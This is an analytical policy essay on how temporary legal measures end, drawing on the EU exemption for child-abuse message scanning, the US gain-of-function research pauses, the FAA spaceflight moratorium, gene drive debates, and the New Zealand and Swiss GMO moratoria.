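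The 58 percent fall in reports still looks like an effect of the first gap. It was large, it began when the law changed, and it has an obvious cause, because a company that supplied a great many reports had stopped scanning. The count doesn't show how many children went unidentified as a result, because a single image may produce several reports and many reports lead to no investigation.

The best figures on the second gap come from Germany. Before the lapse, the federal police (BKA) warned of a "drastic" fall in reports. In June, Meister published the federal government's answer to a member of parliament and the BKA's reply to his own enquiry. The police were still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month from NCMEC. The numbers had fallen slightly, but the BKA said they often fluctuated and it could not yet find a concrete link to the lapse.

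Meister's conclusion that the exemption is unnecessary goes further than the evidence. The figures cover one country and less than three months, and they include material from public posts and cloud storage, which the lapse did not affect. More importantly, reports may have held up because large companies kept scanning even though the law probably forbade it. If those companies had obeyed the strict reading, the result could have been much more like 2021. A legislature can hardly justify dropping an exemption by assuming that companies will break the law without it.

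The EPP Group said the lapse had caused as many as 55,000 reports of child abuse to be missed every day. The number must have been far lower, because NCMEC's reports concerning the EU contained only about 7,200 files a day in 2024, when scanning was legal. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports a more measured warning from Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU's police agency, who expressed grave concern about the effect on criminal investigations. Steady totals do not rule out such an effect. Yubo, for example, recorded 3,742 cases of adults soliciting children in 2024, and if a service of that size stopped scanning, the drop would be hard to notice among millions of files from Meta.

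The exemption required providers to report every year on the cases they found and their errors, so better data should have been available. But the Commission did not issue a standard form until November 2024, more than three years after the exemption began. Providers said this was too late for the period under review and used their own formats, and several governments supplied partial data or none. The duty to report lapsed with the exemption, just as the information became most useful. A drafter who wants to know what a lapse does should set the reporting format at the start and put the reporting duty in a provision that lasts at least a year longer than the rest.

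### Why the lawmakers could not agree

The Commission had proposed a permanent law on child sexual abuse online in May 2022, and the exemption was meant to last until that law was ready. On 19 December 2025, with negotiations still under way, the Commission proposed extending the exemption unchanged until April 2028. The member states' governments supported this in the Council.

On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for a narrower extension of the exemption, lasting only until 3 August 2027. Providers could have looked only for material that someone had already identified as abuse, or that a user, a trusted flagger or a specialist organisation had reported. They could have scanned only the messages of people whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of a connection with such material. Encrypted messages would have been excluded.

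Talks between the two institutions broke down on 16 March, after two rounds. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports that the Council's negotiators had some freedom to change the dates but none to change the scope, on which Parliament would not give way. A spokesperson for the Council presidency said most governments thought Parliament's limits would make the exemption ineffective. Ten days later, Parliament rejected the Commission's text by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions.

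Child-protection groups objected to limiting the search to known material. The fingerprint databases grow only when somebody finds and verifies a new image, as the Internet Watch Foundation explains, so a ban on looking for new images would gradually make the search for known ones less useful. Images made with generative AI are new by definition. Grooming often involves no image, and victims may not understand what is happening or may be too frightened to report it. ECLAG, a coalition of children's rights organisations, called the lapse "entirely avoidable" in its reaction to the failed talks (2026), and 247 organisations signed a joint protest.

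Privacy advocates object that scanning examines the messages of everyone on a service, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The lawmakers accept that it interferes with all users' rights, and that confidential communication also matters to victims seeking help. Birgit Sippel, who led Parliament's work on the extension and supported having one, argued that narrower rules would be more likely to survive a court challenge. A mistaken report can put a family photograph, or a teenager's own picture, in front of the police. According to Meister, only slightly more than half of the reports NCMEC sent to the BKA were relevant under criminal law.

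The error rates that companies report do little to settle this. Meta reported 0.12 percent for 2024, but it counted only items it restored after users appealed, so it missed errors that nobody challenged. Yubo, which looks for new images and grooming, found that its moderators took no action in 13 percent of the cases its tools had flagged as grooming, down from 20 percent the year before. Parliament wanted to stop this kind of scanning, which finds abuse that can't be found by matching against a database. Whether it finds enough to justify the errors depends partly on evidence, and the reports that governments and companies filed under the exemption were too patchy to provide it.

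The fallback law affected the bargaining too. For governments and child-protection groups, a lapse was a serious loss. Members of Parliament who disliked mass scanning could regard the strict ePrivacy rules as acceptable, or even better than the Council's text, so they had less reason to compromise. Anyone negotiating a renewal should work out which side would accept the fallback law, because that side can wait.

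### What the lawmakers restored

In July the Council sent the proposal back to Parliament for a second reading, which has a different voting rule. At a first reading, a proposal needs more votes for it than against it. At a second reading, the Council's text passes unless a majority of all members, at present 360, votes to reject or amend it. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text and 276 voted against rejection, leaving the opponents 46 votes short of the threshold, as the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) explains.

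The digital-rights network EDRi complained in *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) that the text had skipped the responsible committee and reached the last session before the summer break, with more than 100 members absent. Absences counted in practice as support for the Council, so an amendment to forbid scanning for grooming failed even though members voted for it by 346 to 254.

The one change that did pass excludes from the restored exemption any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be applied" matter because a company could check a file on the sender's phone before encrypting it. The Internet Watch Foundation favours this method, which it calls upload prevention, and argues that it leaves encryption intact. EDRi considers it a form of surveillance and reads the new wording as protection against it. France accepted the text so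 that reporting could resume, but in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) it regretted the exclusion and called the wording very broad.

The Council approved the amended text on 23 July. It took effect on 31 July and applies until 3 April 2028. It restored most of the earlier conditions, including yearly reports, human review and deletion of data within 12 months. Companies that were already using a scanning tool without having completed the required consultation with a data-protection authority have an eight-month grace period if they start the consultation within one month and cooperate.

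Lawmakers could not extend the old regulation after it expired, so they had to adopt a new one (Tar, 2026, *Online platforms could regain EU legal basis to voluntarily detect child abuse*). No article in the new regulation makes it apply to the 17-week lapse. If a user brings a claim over a message that a company scanned in May 2026, the court will have to decide it under the fallback law.

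## Choosing between a fixed end date and a condition

Once drafters know the fallback law, they can choose what should bring it into force. A temporary measure can end on a date written into its text, when someone meets a condition such as finishing a study, or when a successor rule takes effect, however long that takes.

| What ends the measure | Typical failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | The date arrives before a successor is ready, so the measure lapses or the legislature keeps moving the date | The EU exemption for message scanning; the US moratorium on safety rules for spaceflight passengers |
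| A condition | Nobody meets the condition, or nobody can tell whether anyone has, and the measure stays in force | The US pause on gain-of-function research that began in 2014 |
| A successor rule taking effect | The successor comes late, or exists on paper before anyone can apply it | The US pause on gain-of-function research that began in 2025 |

If a replacement is late, a rule with a fixed end date lapses, which hurts the people who rely on it. A rule that lasts until a condition is met, such as the replacement being ready, stays in force and keeps restricting people who want it gone. Anyone proposing a moratorium on gene drives (engineered genes that spread through wild populations) or a federal limit on state AI laws faces the same choice.

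Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. Scientists who do this work say it helps them design vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. The US government has paused the research twice, both times without setting an end date.

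### The pause of 2014 to 2017

On 17 October 2014 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily between mammals through the respiratory tract. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

The pause was to last until public deliberation produced a new policy, which took more than three years. A federal biosecurity advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, drawing on a commissioned analysis of risks and benefits. In January 2017 the White House told agencies what a review procedure had to include before they could resume funding. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) took another eleven months to adopt one. Its research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), lifted the pause on 19 December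 2017.

Exemptions reduced the burden of the wait. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. Several of the exempted projects adapted the MERS virus to mice because researchers needed an animal for testing vaccines and drugs.

The framework that ended the pause applied to proposals likely to create or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", a pathogen that could spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill. Before NIH funded such a proposal, a panel at HHS had to weigh the risks against the benefits and ask whether a safer method could answer the same question.

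The pause ended only when the framework was in place, so no gap opened between them. Critics complained instead that both measures covered too little. In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, Britschgi (2025) reports that the HHS panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all proceed unchanged, and that NIH kept funding work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause. NIH has maintained that this work fell outside the definition. The dispute is hard to settle from outside, partly because the agency that paid for the research also decided which projects the rules covered.

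### A successor withdrawn the day before it began

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a policy that merged the 2017 framework with the rules on "dual-use" research, whose results someone could misuse to cause harm. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), federally funded institutions had prepared for it. Researchers would have had to assess their work when they applied for a grant, and the federal sponsor would have had to approve a risk management plan before funding the work.

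On 5 May, the day before the policy was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order directed OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, by 2 September, and to issue guidance on suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

The order defined this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, that could have significant consequences for society, and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes:

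- making the agent's effects more harmful;
- weakening the immune response to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resist treatments or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The suspension was to last "at least until the completion of the policy", so it had a minimum length but no maximum. OSTP released the replacement policy on 28 July 2026, 449 days after the order and 329 days past the deadline. The order had also given OSTP 90 days to revise its rules on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. The revised rules came out on 5 November 2026, 549 days after the order, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

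Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who briefly advised NIH on the new policy, told Britschgi that the White House had no practical reason to miss the September deadline. Nickels said the arguments he heard were about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. The order set no consequence for missing the deadline. The pause also made delay easier for OSTP, which could say that the most dangerous work had already stopped.

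### Which rules applied in between

There was no simple answer to which rules applied during the 449 days. The order told OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 policy but did not repeal it. On 7 May, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) withdrew the agency's instructions for applying that policy, and NIH stopped accepting applications for research that met the order's definition. The Congressional Research Service noted that no other federal agency had issued a notice or guidance by 9 May.

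| Rule | Position from May 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The pause under Executive Order 14292 | Applied to federally funded research that met the order's definition |
| The 2024 policy | NIH withdrew its instructions for applying it; some universities kept following it, at least for other funders |
| The older policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017 | Unclear, because the 2024 policy was meant to replace them |
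| The Federal Select Agent Program | Still regulated who could possess, use or transfer listed agents and toxins, whoever paid for the research |
| NIH's guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA | Still required local biosafety committees to oversee the work |

The status of the three older policies depended on whether the 2024 policy had ever taken effect. NIH described it as a proposed policy that had been set to start on 6 May, which suggests that it had not taken effect and that the older policies still applied. The University of Michigan's *New Federal Policy on Research with Pathogens and Biological Toxins* (2025), however, told researchers to keep meeting the expectations of the "current" 2024 policy.

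Other universities chose differently. Temple University regarded its rollout of the 2024 policy as superseded. *New DURC Policy Upgrade* (Murray and Slupianek, 2025) told Temple staff that two university committees would review dual-use research case by case. The University of California took a middle course. According to UCSB's *Impact of EO on DURC-PEPP Policy Implementation*, its campuses were to apply the university's version of the 2024 policy to research paid for by any funder that had not withdrawn the policy, and to pause all dangerous gain-of-function research. Two projects in one laboratory could therefore come under different rules because different agencies paid for them.

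The University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* warned that researchers who believed the order did not cover their work had no clear guidance on how to show this, and suggested that they ask the official who managed their grant.

The order was stricter than the policy it displaced for research that met the definition. The gap was in research that nearly met the definition. The 2024 policy would have required federal review of much of that work before NIH funded it, and after 7 May NIH had no equivalent. Privately funded research had no general oversight before or after the order. The order gave OSTP 180 days to produce a strategy for such research, but the July 2026 policy only assigned a working group to explore the options.

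### What the second pause stopped

On 18 June 2025 NIH began suspending funding for projects that met the definition, and ending funding for those run by foreign institutions in countries such as China. The order had allowed agency heads to make exceptions if they reported them to OSTP, but NIH's second notice, also titled *Implementation Update* (2025), ruled out requests for exceptions. It gave institutions until 30 June to search their NIH-funded work for projects the agency had missed.

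In July NIH suspended 40 projects, and almost nobody was satisfied with the selection. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The agency also stopped some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. Almost none of the projects involved viruses, the main concern of those who had campaigned for the pause. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers molecular biologist and prominent critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu should have been on the list. He accused NIH's virology staff of deliberately not reporting them.

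Ebright is alleging a motive, but staff hurriedly applying a vague definition could have produced the same list. The list matters for the choice of ending because early mistakes in a pause without an end date last until someone corrects them. The 2014 pause covered three named groups of viruses and allowed exemptions. The 2025 pause had a much broader definition and no way to exempt a project that NIH judged to meet it, so tuberculosis researchers were still waiting when the new policy appeared a year later.

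### What the 2026 policy covers

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, for which the 2017 framework had only required an extra review. Its definition keeps the seven outcomes but is wider than the order's definition because it also covers research with a substantial risk of producing one of them, and the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The policy also replaces the earlier lists of pathogens with a test based on possible consequences, so it can apply to any biological agent.

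Potential dangerous gain-of-function research, a separate category, can still receive funding. The researcher and a review committee at the institution must first write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. An independent federal body then checks that the work will not cross into the prohibited category. It has 90 days where practicable, or 30 for work tied to a declared emergency or critical to national security.

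The policy bars funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern elsewhere abroad. If work in another country with weak oversight could reasonably threaten public health or security, the funding agency must assess its risk.

Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either gain-of-function category. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A researcher whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution can lose its current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

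The policy does not ban privately funded research of these kinds, but institutions that take federal money must report it every year. It also allows purely computational work, such as designing an organism with software, unless a country or institution of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that a new group of officials will monitor the field.

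The policy has no expiry date. OSTP must review it at least every four years, but the policy stays in force if the review is late. This is a sensible precaution because OSTP missed its last deadline.

### A condition that moved

The pause continued after the policy was released because the condition for ending it had changed. The order had required the pause to last at least until the policy was completed. In June 2025, NIH said it would last at least until the policy was *implemented*. The 2026 policy keeps the pause in place until agencies have issued guidance and the review mechanisms exist, as NIH confirmed in its notice of 28 July 2026, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

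It makes sense to keep the pause until the review process is working. If the pause had ended on 28 July, researchers would have had to send proposals to a review body that did not exist. The 2017 pause ended in the same two steps, with White House guidance first and a working procedure at HHS eleven months later. However, the 2026 text is unclear in three ways about when the condition is met.

One passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue the guidance, but another tells funding agencies to send guidance to institutions within 120 days. The start date is also unclear, because the policy is dated 20 July but came out on 28 July. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the release, while CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* put the expected start in mid-November,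 which fits the earlier date. The guidance was therefore due on 17 or 25 November 2026 under the 120-day deadline, or in January 2027 under the 180-day one.

It is also unclear whether every agency must finish before the pause ends for any of them. The policy refers to "departments and agencies" together, while NIH told its researchers to wait for NIH's own requirements. No official is responsible for declaring that the condition is met.

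Institutions have 180 days to set up their own committees and procedures, and must do so before they send an agency a proposal for potentially dangerous work. Some laboratories could therefore still be unable to apply after the pause has formally ended.

### Too loose, too broad and too slow

Most of the complaints about slowness came before July 2026, from people who wanted stricter rules and also worried that the result would be too weak. Ebright feared that the policy would cover only research in China and other countries of concern. He said this would be a "tragic error", since the same experiments are as dangerous in the United States. The final policy went further. Others had been disappointed that the 2025 order suspended the research, when an earlier draft had reportedly banned it.

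Scientific societies found the final policy too broad. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down the categories the policy defines would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) which specific gap the new oversight committee would fill. Complaints about the 2017 panel, which saw only a handful of experiments, point to one such gap.

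Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of this research, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. The policy's wording supports his view. Research counts as dangerous only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", and the examples range from a surge in hospital admissions to lost agricultural trade. That phrase could cover most work on infectious disease or very little of it, depending on whether a cautious university or an ambitious researcher is interpreting it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, expects the cautious interpretation to prevail and to discourage infectious-disease research generally.

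NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defends the policy on the principle that some research is too risky to pursue, and that researchers and institutions should be accountable for identifying it. That principle does not depend on how long the pause lasted, but the delay was meant to let OSTP define the covered research clearly, as the order required. After 449 days, the main criticism, even from some supporters of tighter rules, was that the policy's wording was vague.

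### A fixed date that Congress keeps moving

Congress made the opposite choice for passenger spaceflight in December 2004, when it barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from setting safety rules to protect people on board commercial spacecraft. The FAA still licenses launches to protect people on the ground, but it can act for those on board only if a design feature or operating practice has caused or nearly caused death or serious injury. Companies must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers must consent to the risk.

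Congress set the moratorium, which the industry calls a learning period, to end after eight years. It has extended it repeatedly since.

| When Congress acted | Law | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act | December 2012 |
| February 2012 | FAA Modernization and Reform Act | October 2015 |
| September 2015 | Short-term aviation extension | Spring 2016 |
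| November 2015 | US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act | October 2023 |
| September 2023 to spring 2024 | Several stopgaps | January 2024, then in stages to May 2024 |
| May 2024 | FAA Reauthorization Act | January 2028 |

Supporters of the original moratorium argued that nobody yet knew what a safe passenger spacecraft looked like. Rules written too early might have locked in an immature design, and companies needed flights to learn from. The end date was based on the assumption that eight years would bring enough flights, but by December 2012 no American commercial spacecraft had carried a paying passenger. Blue Origin flew its first paying passenger in July 2021, almost seventeen years after the law passed. Supporters of the early extensions therefore had a sound argument, because the evidence the moratorium was meant to produce did not exist.

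By 2023 that argument was weaker. Three companies were flying private passengers, though infrequently and in very different vehicles. The industry argued that it still had too little experience for useful rules, that its own voluntary standards were developing, and that the FAA's space office was already struggling to process launch licences. The RAND Corporation, in an independent review of the industry's readiness that Congress had requested, recommended letting the moratorium expire, but Congress extended it for more than four years.

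Opponents have objected from the start that the law makes regulators wait for deaths. In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one of its pilots. A year later Congress extended the moratorium by eight years.

The spaceflight moratorium's fixed date forced a decision each time, which the gain-of-function pauses never did. OSTP could prolong its pause by not finishing a document, while supporters of the moratorium had to get a new date through both chambers. But moving the date was easier than deciding what should follow it. Supporters also usually got the new date through in large bills that Congress needed to pass for other reasons, such as keeping the FAA funded, so we can infer little from those votes about members' views on passenger safety.

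Expiry in this case would have had little immediate effect. If Congress had let the date pass in 2023, the FAA would have gained the power to propose rules, but the usual consultation would have taken many months before any of them applied to the industry.

### Using a condition and a date together

The choice, like the decision whether a rule should expire at all, depends largely on whether a gap or an overlong measure would do more harm. An accident with an altered virus could be irreversible, which favours tying a pause on such research to a condition, so that it stays in force if its replacement is late. A fixed date suits a moratorium on regulation if, as with spaceflight, nothing drastic happens when it ends.

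An end date works better if it reflects how fast the evidence will arrive. Congress could have ended the spaceflight moratorium after a set number of passenger flights, with a final date in case that number was never reached. But with a flight count, frequent flights of one company's design could trigger rules for vehicles that had hardly flown.

A condition needs more drafting than a date, because somebody has to decide whether it has been met. The best conditions refer to an act that a named official performs in public. "When the research is safe" invites endless argument, and "when the policy is complete" turned out to be ambiguous as well. For the 2025 pause, four provisions would have removed most of the uncertainty:

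1. The pause ends for each agency's grants 30 days after OSTP publishes a notice that the agency has issued its guidance and that the review body is accepting proposals.
2. If OSTP has published no notice by a set date, the 2024 policy takes effect and governs the paused projects until a replacement is ready.
3. Until then, an agency head may exempt a project for stated reasons, and must publish the exemption.
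4. Every six months OSTP publishes a list of the projects still paused and the work that remains before the pause can end.

The second provision matters most because it replaces an open-ended wait with a known set of rules that takes effect if the deadline is missed. It also gives the office writing the replacement a reason to finish if it dislikes those rules, as this administration did.

A default successor is more secure in a statute than in an executive order, because a president can amend an order at any time and move the date. The successor also has to be a rule that people can apply at short notice. Universities could have applied the 2024 policy in May 2025 because they had already spent a year preparing for it, but it would have become harder to revive with each month they spent dismantling those preparations.

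## Using a moratorium to buy time for a permanent rule

Besides deciding how a moratorium ends, drafters need to decide what should exist by then. Most moratoria are meant to produce evidence about a technology, or a permanent law and a body that can apply it. The pause on gain-of-function research that began in 2025, for example, was meant to last until a policy and a review mechanism were in place. A drafter should be able to say in a sentence what the moratorium is meant to produce, and who will deliver it, because otherwise it only postpones the argument over a permanent rule.

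The four cases in this section turned out differently. Governments have never agreed on a moratorium for gene drives. New Zealand had a new law ready on the night its moratorium on releasing genetically modified organisms ended. Switzerland has extended its moratorium on growing genetically modified crops five times. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired with nothing in its place.

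### Gene drives: no moratorium agreed

An animal normally passes each copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share towards 100%, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, for instance by making females infertile.

If a gene drive copies itself perfectly, does not harm its carriers and starts in 1 percent of gene copies, the share of copies without the drive is squared in every generation, falling from 0.99 to 0.98 to 0.96. About 92 percent of copies carry the drive after eight generations, and more than 99 percent do after nine. Real drives would spread less effectively, because many of them harm their carriers and wild populations can evolve resistance. Even so, a small field trial could turn into a permanent release, possibly in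 several countries, which is the main reason critics want governments to agree on rules first.

The obvious forum for a moratorium on gene drives is the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. At its conference in Cancún in December 2016, campaign groups, supported by some countries, asked for a moratorium. Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting* reports that the final agreement only urged caution in field tests. The convention's decision, *Synthetic biology*, notes that a 2014 paragraph urging governments to be cautious and to assess risks before approving field trials "can also apply to some living modified organisms containing gene drives".

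Scientists who work on gene drives were relieved. Andrea Crisanti, who studies malaria at Imperial College London, told Scientific American that a moratorium "would have been a disaster for developing the technology". Crisanti and others feared that it would scare away funders and prevent field tests. This is a serious objection to any moratorium meant to produce evidence, because a ban that covers research may prevent the studies that would justify ending it. Critics can answer that a field test of a gene drive carries some of the same risk as a full release. Cage experiments and computer models avoid that risk but cannot show how a drive behaves in the wild.

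The parties took up the question again in Egypt in November 2018. The draft text included, in brackets, an option for governments to refrain from any release, even an experimental one. According to Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction*, the adopted text instead called on governments to consider a release only after a case-by-case risk assessment, with measures in place to manage the risks. Where appropriate, governments should also seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

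Campaigners disagreed about how much they had won. Some welcomed the reference to consent, but Guy Kastler of La Via Campesina, an international peasants' movement, said in a press release quoted by Intellectual Property Watch (2018) that the UN "should have decided a clear moratorium on gene drives". He also said "we can't accept" the risks. Someone who holds that view wants a permanent ban and would not see any study or rule produced during a moratorium as a reason to end it, but researchers wanted a route to releasing gene-drive organisms.

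The 2018 text still worked somewhat like a moratorium. The parties expected an expert group to write guidance on assessing gene drives, and a member of a non-profit that followed the talks told Down To Earth that responsible states would wait for it. The guidance took until the conference in Cali, Colombia, in late 2024. In its *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition that supports such research, called the guidance balanced and praised it for considering benefits as well as risks. Any informal reason the missing guidance gave states to wait has now gone, and no government had to vote to remove it.

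Critics were less pleased with the Cali meeting's other decision, which covered synthetic biology, the broader field that includes gene drives. In 2022 the parties had set up a process to watch for new developments in the field. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) complained in *COP16* that the new decision did not explicitly continue this process and left a smaller assessment in its place. Lim (2025) reports in *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* that a small minority of countries blocked work on further risk-assessment guidance at a meeting in Panama a year after the Cali meeting. Both accounts come from Third World Network, which campaigns for stricter rules.

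The closest vote on a moratorium took place in October 2025 at the Abu Dhabi congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, public agencies and conservation groups. Motion 133 proposed a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. One version of the text, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), covered modified wild organisms that can reproduce and spread, including gene drives and altered communities of microbes, as well as the spraying of genetic material to silence genes in the wild. Members approved several amendments and then rejected the motion, according to the official results from IUCN (2025). The campaign group Beyond GM's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) reports a margin of one vote.

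At the same congress, 88 percent voted for a general policy on synthetic biology, according to Revive & Restore (2025), an organisation that promotes genetic technology in conservation. The two results suggest that members wanted a framework but disagreed over whether it should include a ban. An IUCN moratorium would not have bound governments, but it could have influenced funders and later treaty talks.

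The parties to the convention met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The draft decision that their scientific advisers had prepared in Nairobi that summer still contained many square brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed on. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026) shows that governments had not even agreed whether the conference would adopt a plan for building countries' expertise or only take note of it, or whether to call the plan voluntary. Third World Network (2026) blamed the unresolved differences partly on a lack of time.

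The conference closed with decisions on synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms. The Convention on Biological Diversity's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists both subjects but does not describe what governments decided, and it announces no moratorium. The next conference is due in Ecuador in 2028.

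Anyone who wants to release a gene-drive organism today therefore has to look at several sets of rules:

- **National law.** The country where the release takes place decides whether to permit it, usually under its biosafety law. A government can also stop a project that it has already approved. Burkina Faso did so in August 2025, when it suspended the work of Target Malaria, a research group that had been releasing modified mosquitoes without gene drives.
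- **The Cartagena Protocol.** This agreement under the convention binds the countries that have joined it, which do not include the United States. Before anyone ships a living modified organism to a member country for a first release, that country must give its informed agreement on the basis of a risk assessment. If a release may spread over a border and do serious harm, the government must notify the countries at risk, but they have no veto.
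- **The 2018 conditions.** These are a call to governments, and the convention has no penalty for ignoring them.
- **The 2024 guidance.** It is voluntary.

An expert group reported to the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) that current synthetic-biology organisms are similar to those the protocol already covers. This weakens the claim that gene drives are wholly unregulated. But the protocol was written mainly with crops in mind, and crops usually disappear when farmers stop planting them, while gene drives are designed to persist. Requiring a country's consent also protects it less when the organism can fly in from a neighbouring country. *Malaria control* (2026), an article on the science news site SciDev.Net, described gene-drive research in November as "nearing Africa", so these problems may soon arise in practice.

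### New Zealand: a successor ready on time

New Zealand began with a clearer idea of what it wanted. A Royal Commission on genetic modification had recommended proceeding with caution while keeping the technology's opportunities open. According to the Ministry for the Environment (2003), the commission made 49 recommendations, and the government froze applications to release modified organisms for two years so that it could carry them out. Parliament wrote into law that the freeze would expire automatically on 29 October 2003.

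The government had a specific problem to fix in those two years. Under the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act of 1996, the regulator, the Environmental Risk Management Authority, could not attach controls when it approved a release. Once released, the organism no longer counted as new and the act stopped applying to it. A cabinet paper from the Ministry for the Environment describes this problem and proposes a middle option, conditional release. This would allow the regulator to let a modified crop out of containment while setting enforceable limits on, for example, where farmers grew it.

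The government set deadlines well before the moratorium ended. Officials consulted the public on conditional release in October and November 2002, about a year into the freeze. Another cabinet paper from the Ministry for the Environment shows that ministers asked the environment minister to report with proposals by 31 January 2003, so that a bill could follow in March. Parliament passed the legislation by 92 votes to 24 in mid-October, about two weeks before the moratorium ended (O'Neill 2003, *NZ biotech welcomes govt's GM decision*). If the work had started six months later, the law would probably have missed the date.

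The bill had to change more than one statute. New Zealand's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Act 2003* made clear that an organism under a conditional release remains a "new organism", so the regulator keeps its authority over it. The *Biosecurity Amendment Act (No 2) 2003* changed the border rules so that a general restriction on clearing new organisms would not block those with a conditional approval. Small conflicts like this can make a successor rule unusable on its first day, and officials can easily miss them if they draft only the main law.

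The New Zealand Government's *New GM legislation in force as moratorium expires* (2003) announced that the new rules would take effect at midnight, as the moratorium ended. Environment minister Marian Hobbs presented them as a cautious way forward that preserved different systems of farming. Opponents thought the law was a mistake. Greenpeace and several local groups launched a "People's Moratorium", arguing that the public and export markets did not want genetically modified crops, according to Greenpeace's *People's Moratorium in New Zealand* (2006). A majority in Parliament had therefore agreed on what should follow the moratorium, but a substantial part of the public never did.

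Two facts make the result a little less impressive. First, the new system faced no immediate test. *Greens say Govt backing off GM food release* (Taylor, 2003) reports that Hobbs had told Parliament that applications to release modified food crops or herds were unlikely "for many years". Second, detailed regulations on conditional release took effect only on 7 November 2008, five years after the law. *NZ Gets New Regulations for Conditional Release of GMOs* (ISAAA, 2008) says they gave applicants more certainty about what information the regulator needed. Companies applying in 2003 could have sought conditional release under the law, but without full instructions for doing so.

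The fallback law probably helped keep the work on schedule. If the freeze had expired without a replacement, the regulator could again only have refused a release or allowed it without controls. Critics of genetic modification had reason to fear uncontrolled releases, and companies had reason to fear that a cautious regulator would always refuse. Extending the freeze would have avoided both outcomes, but the government had already decided that it wanted a system of controlled releases.

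### Switzerland: a five-year moratorium that may last 25

On 27 November 2005, about 56 percent of Swiss voters, with a majority in every canton, approved a popular initiative that imposed a five-year moratorium on genetically modified organisms in agriculture. The ban covers commercial use of modified plants, seed and farm animals. Researchers can still run field trials with a permit, so the Swiss moratorium avoided the problem that worried Crisanti. Imports of modified food and feed come under separate rules.

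Parliament has extended the ban each time it has been due to end.

| Old end date | New end date | Main reason for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | November 2013 | To wait for a national research programme on the benefits and risks of modified plants |
| November 2013 | December 2017 | To consider the programme's results and prepare rules for growing modified and ordinary crops near each other |
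| December 2017 | December 2021 | Farmers and consumers showed little demand for modified crops, and Parliament rejected the government's rules for growing them |
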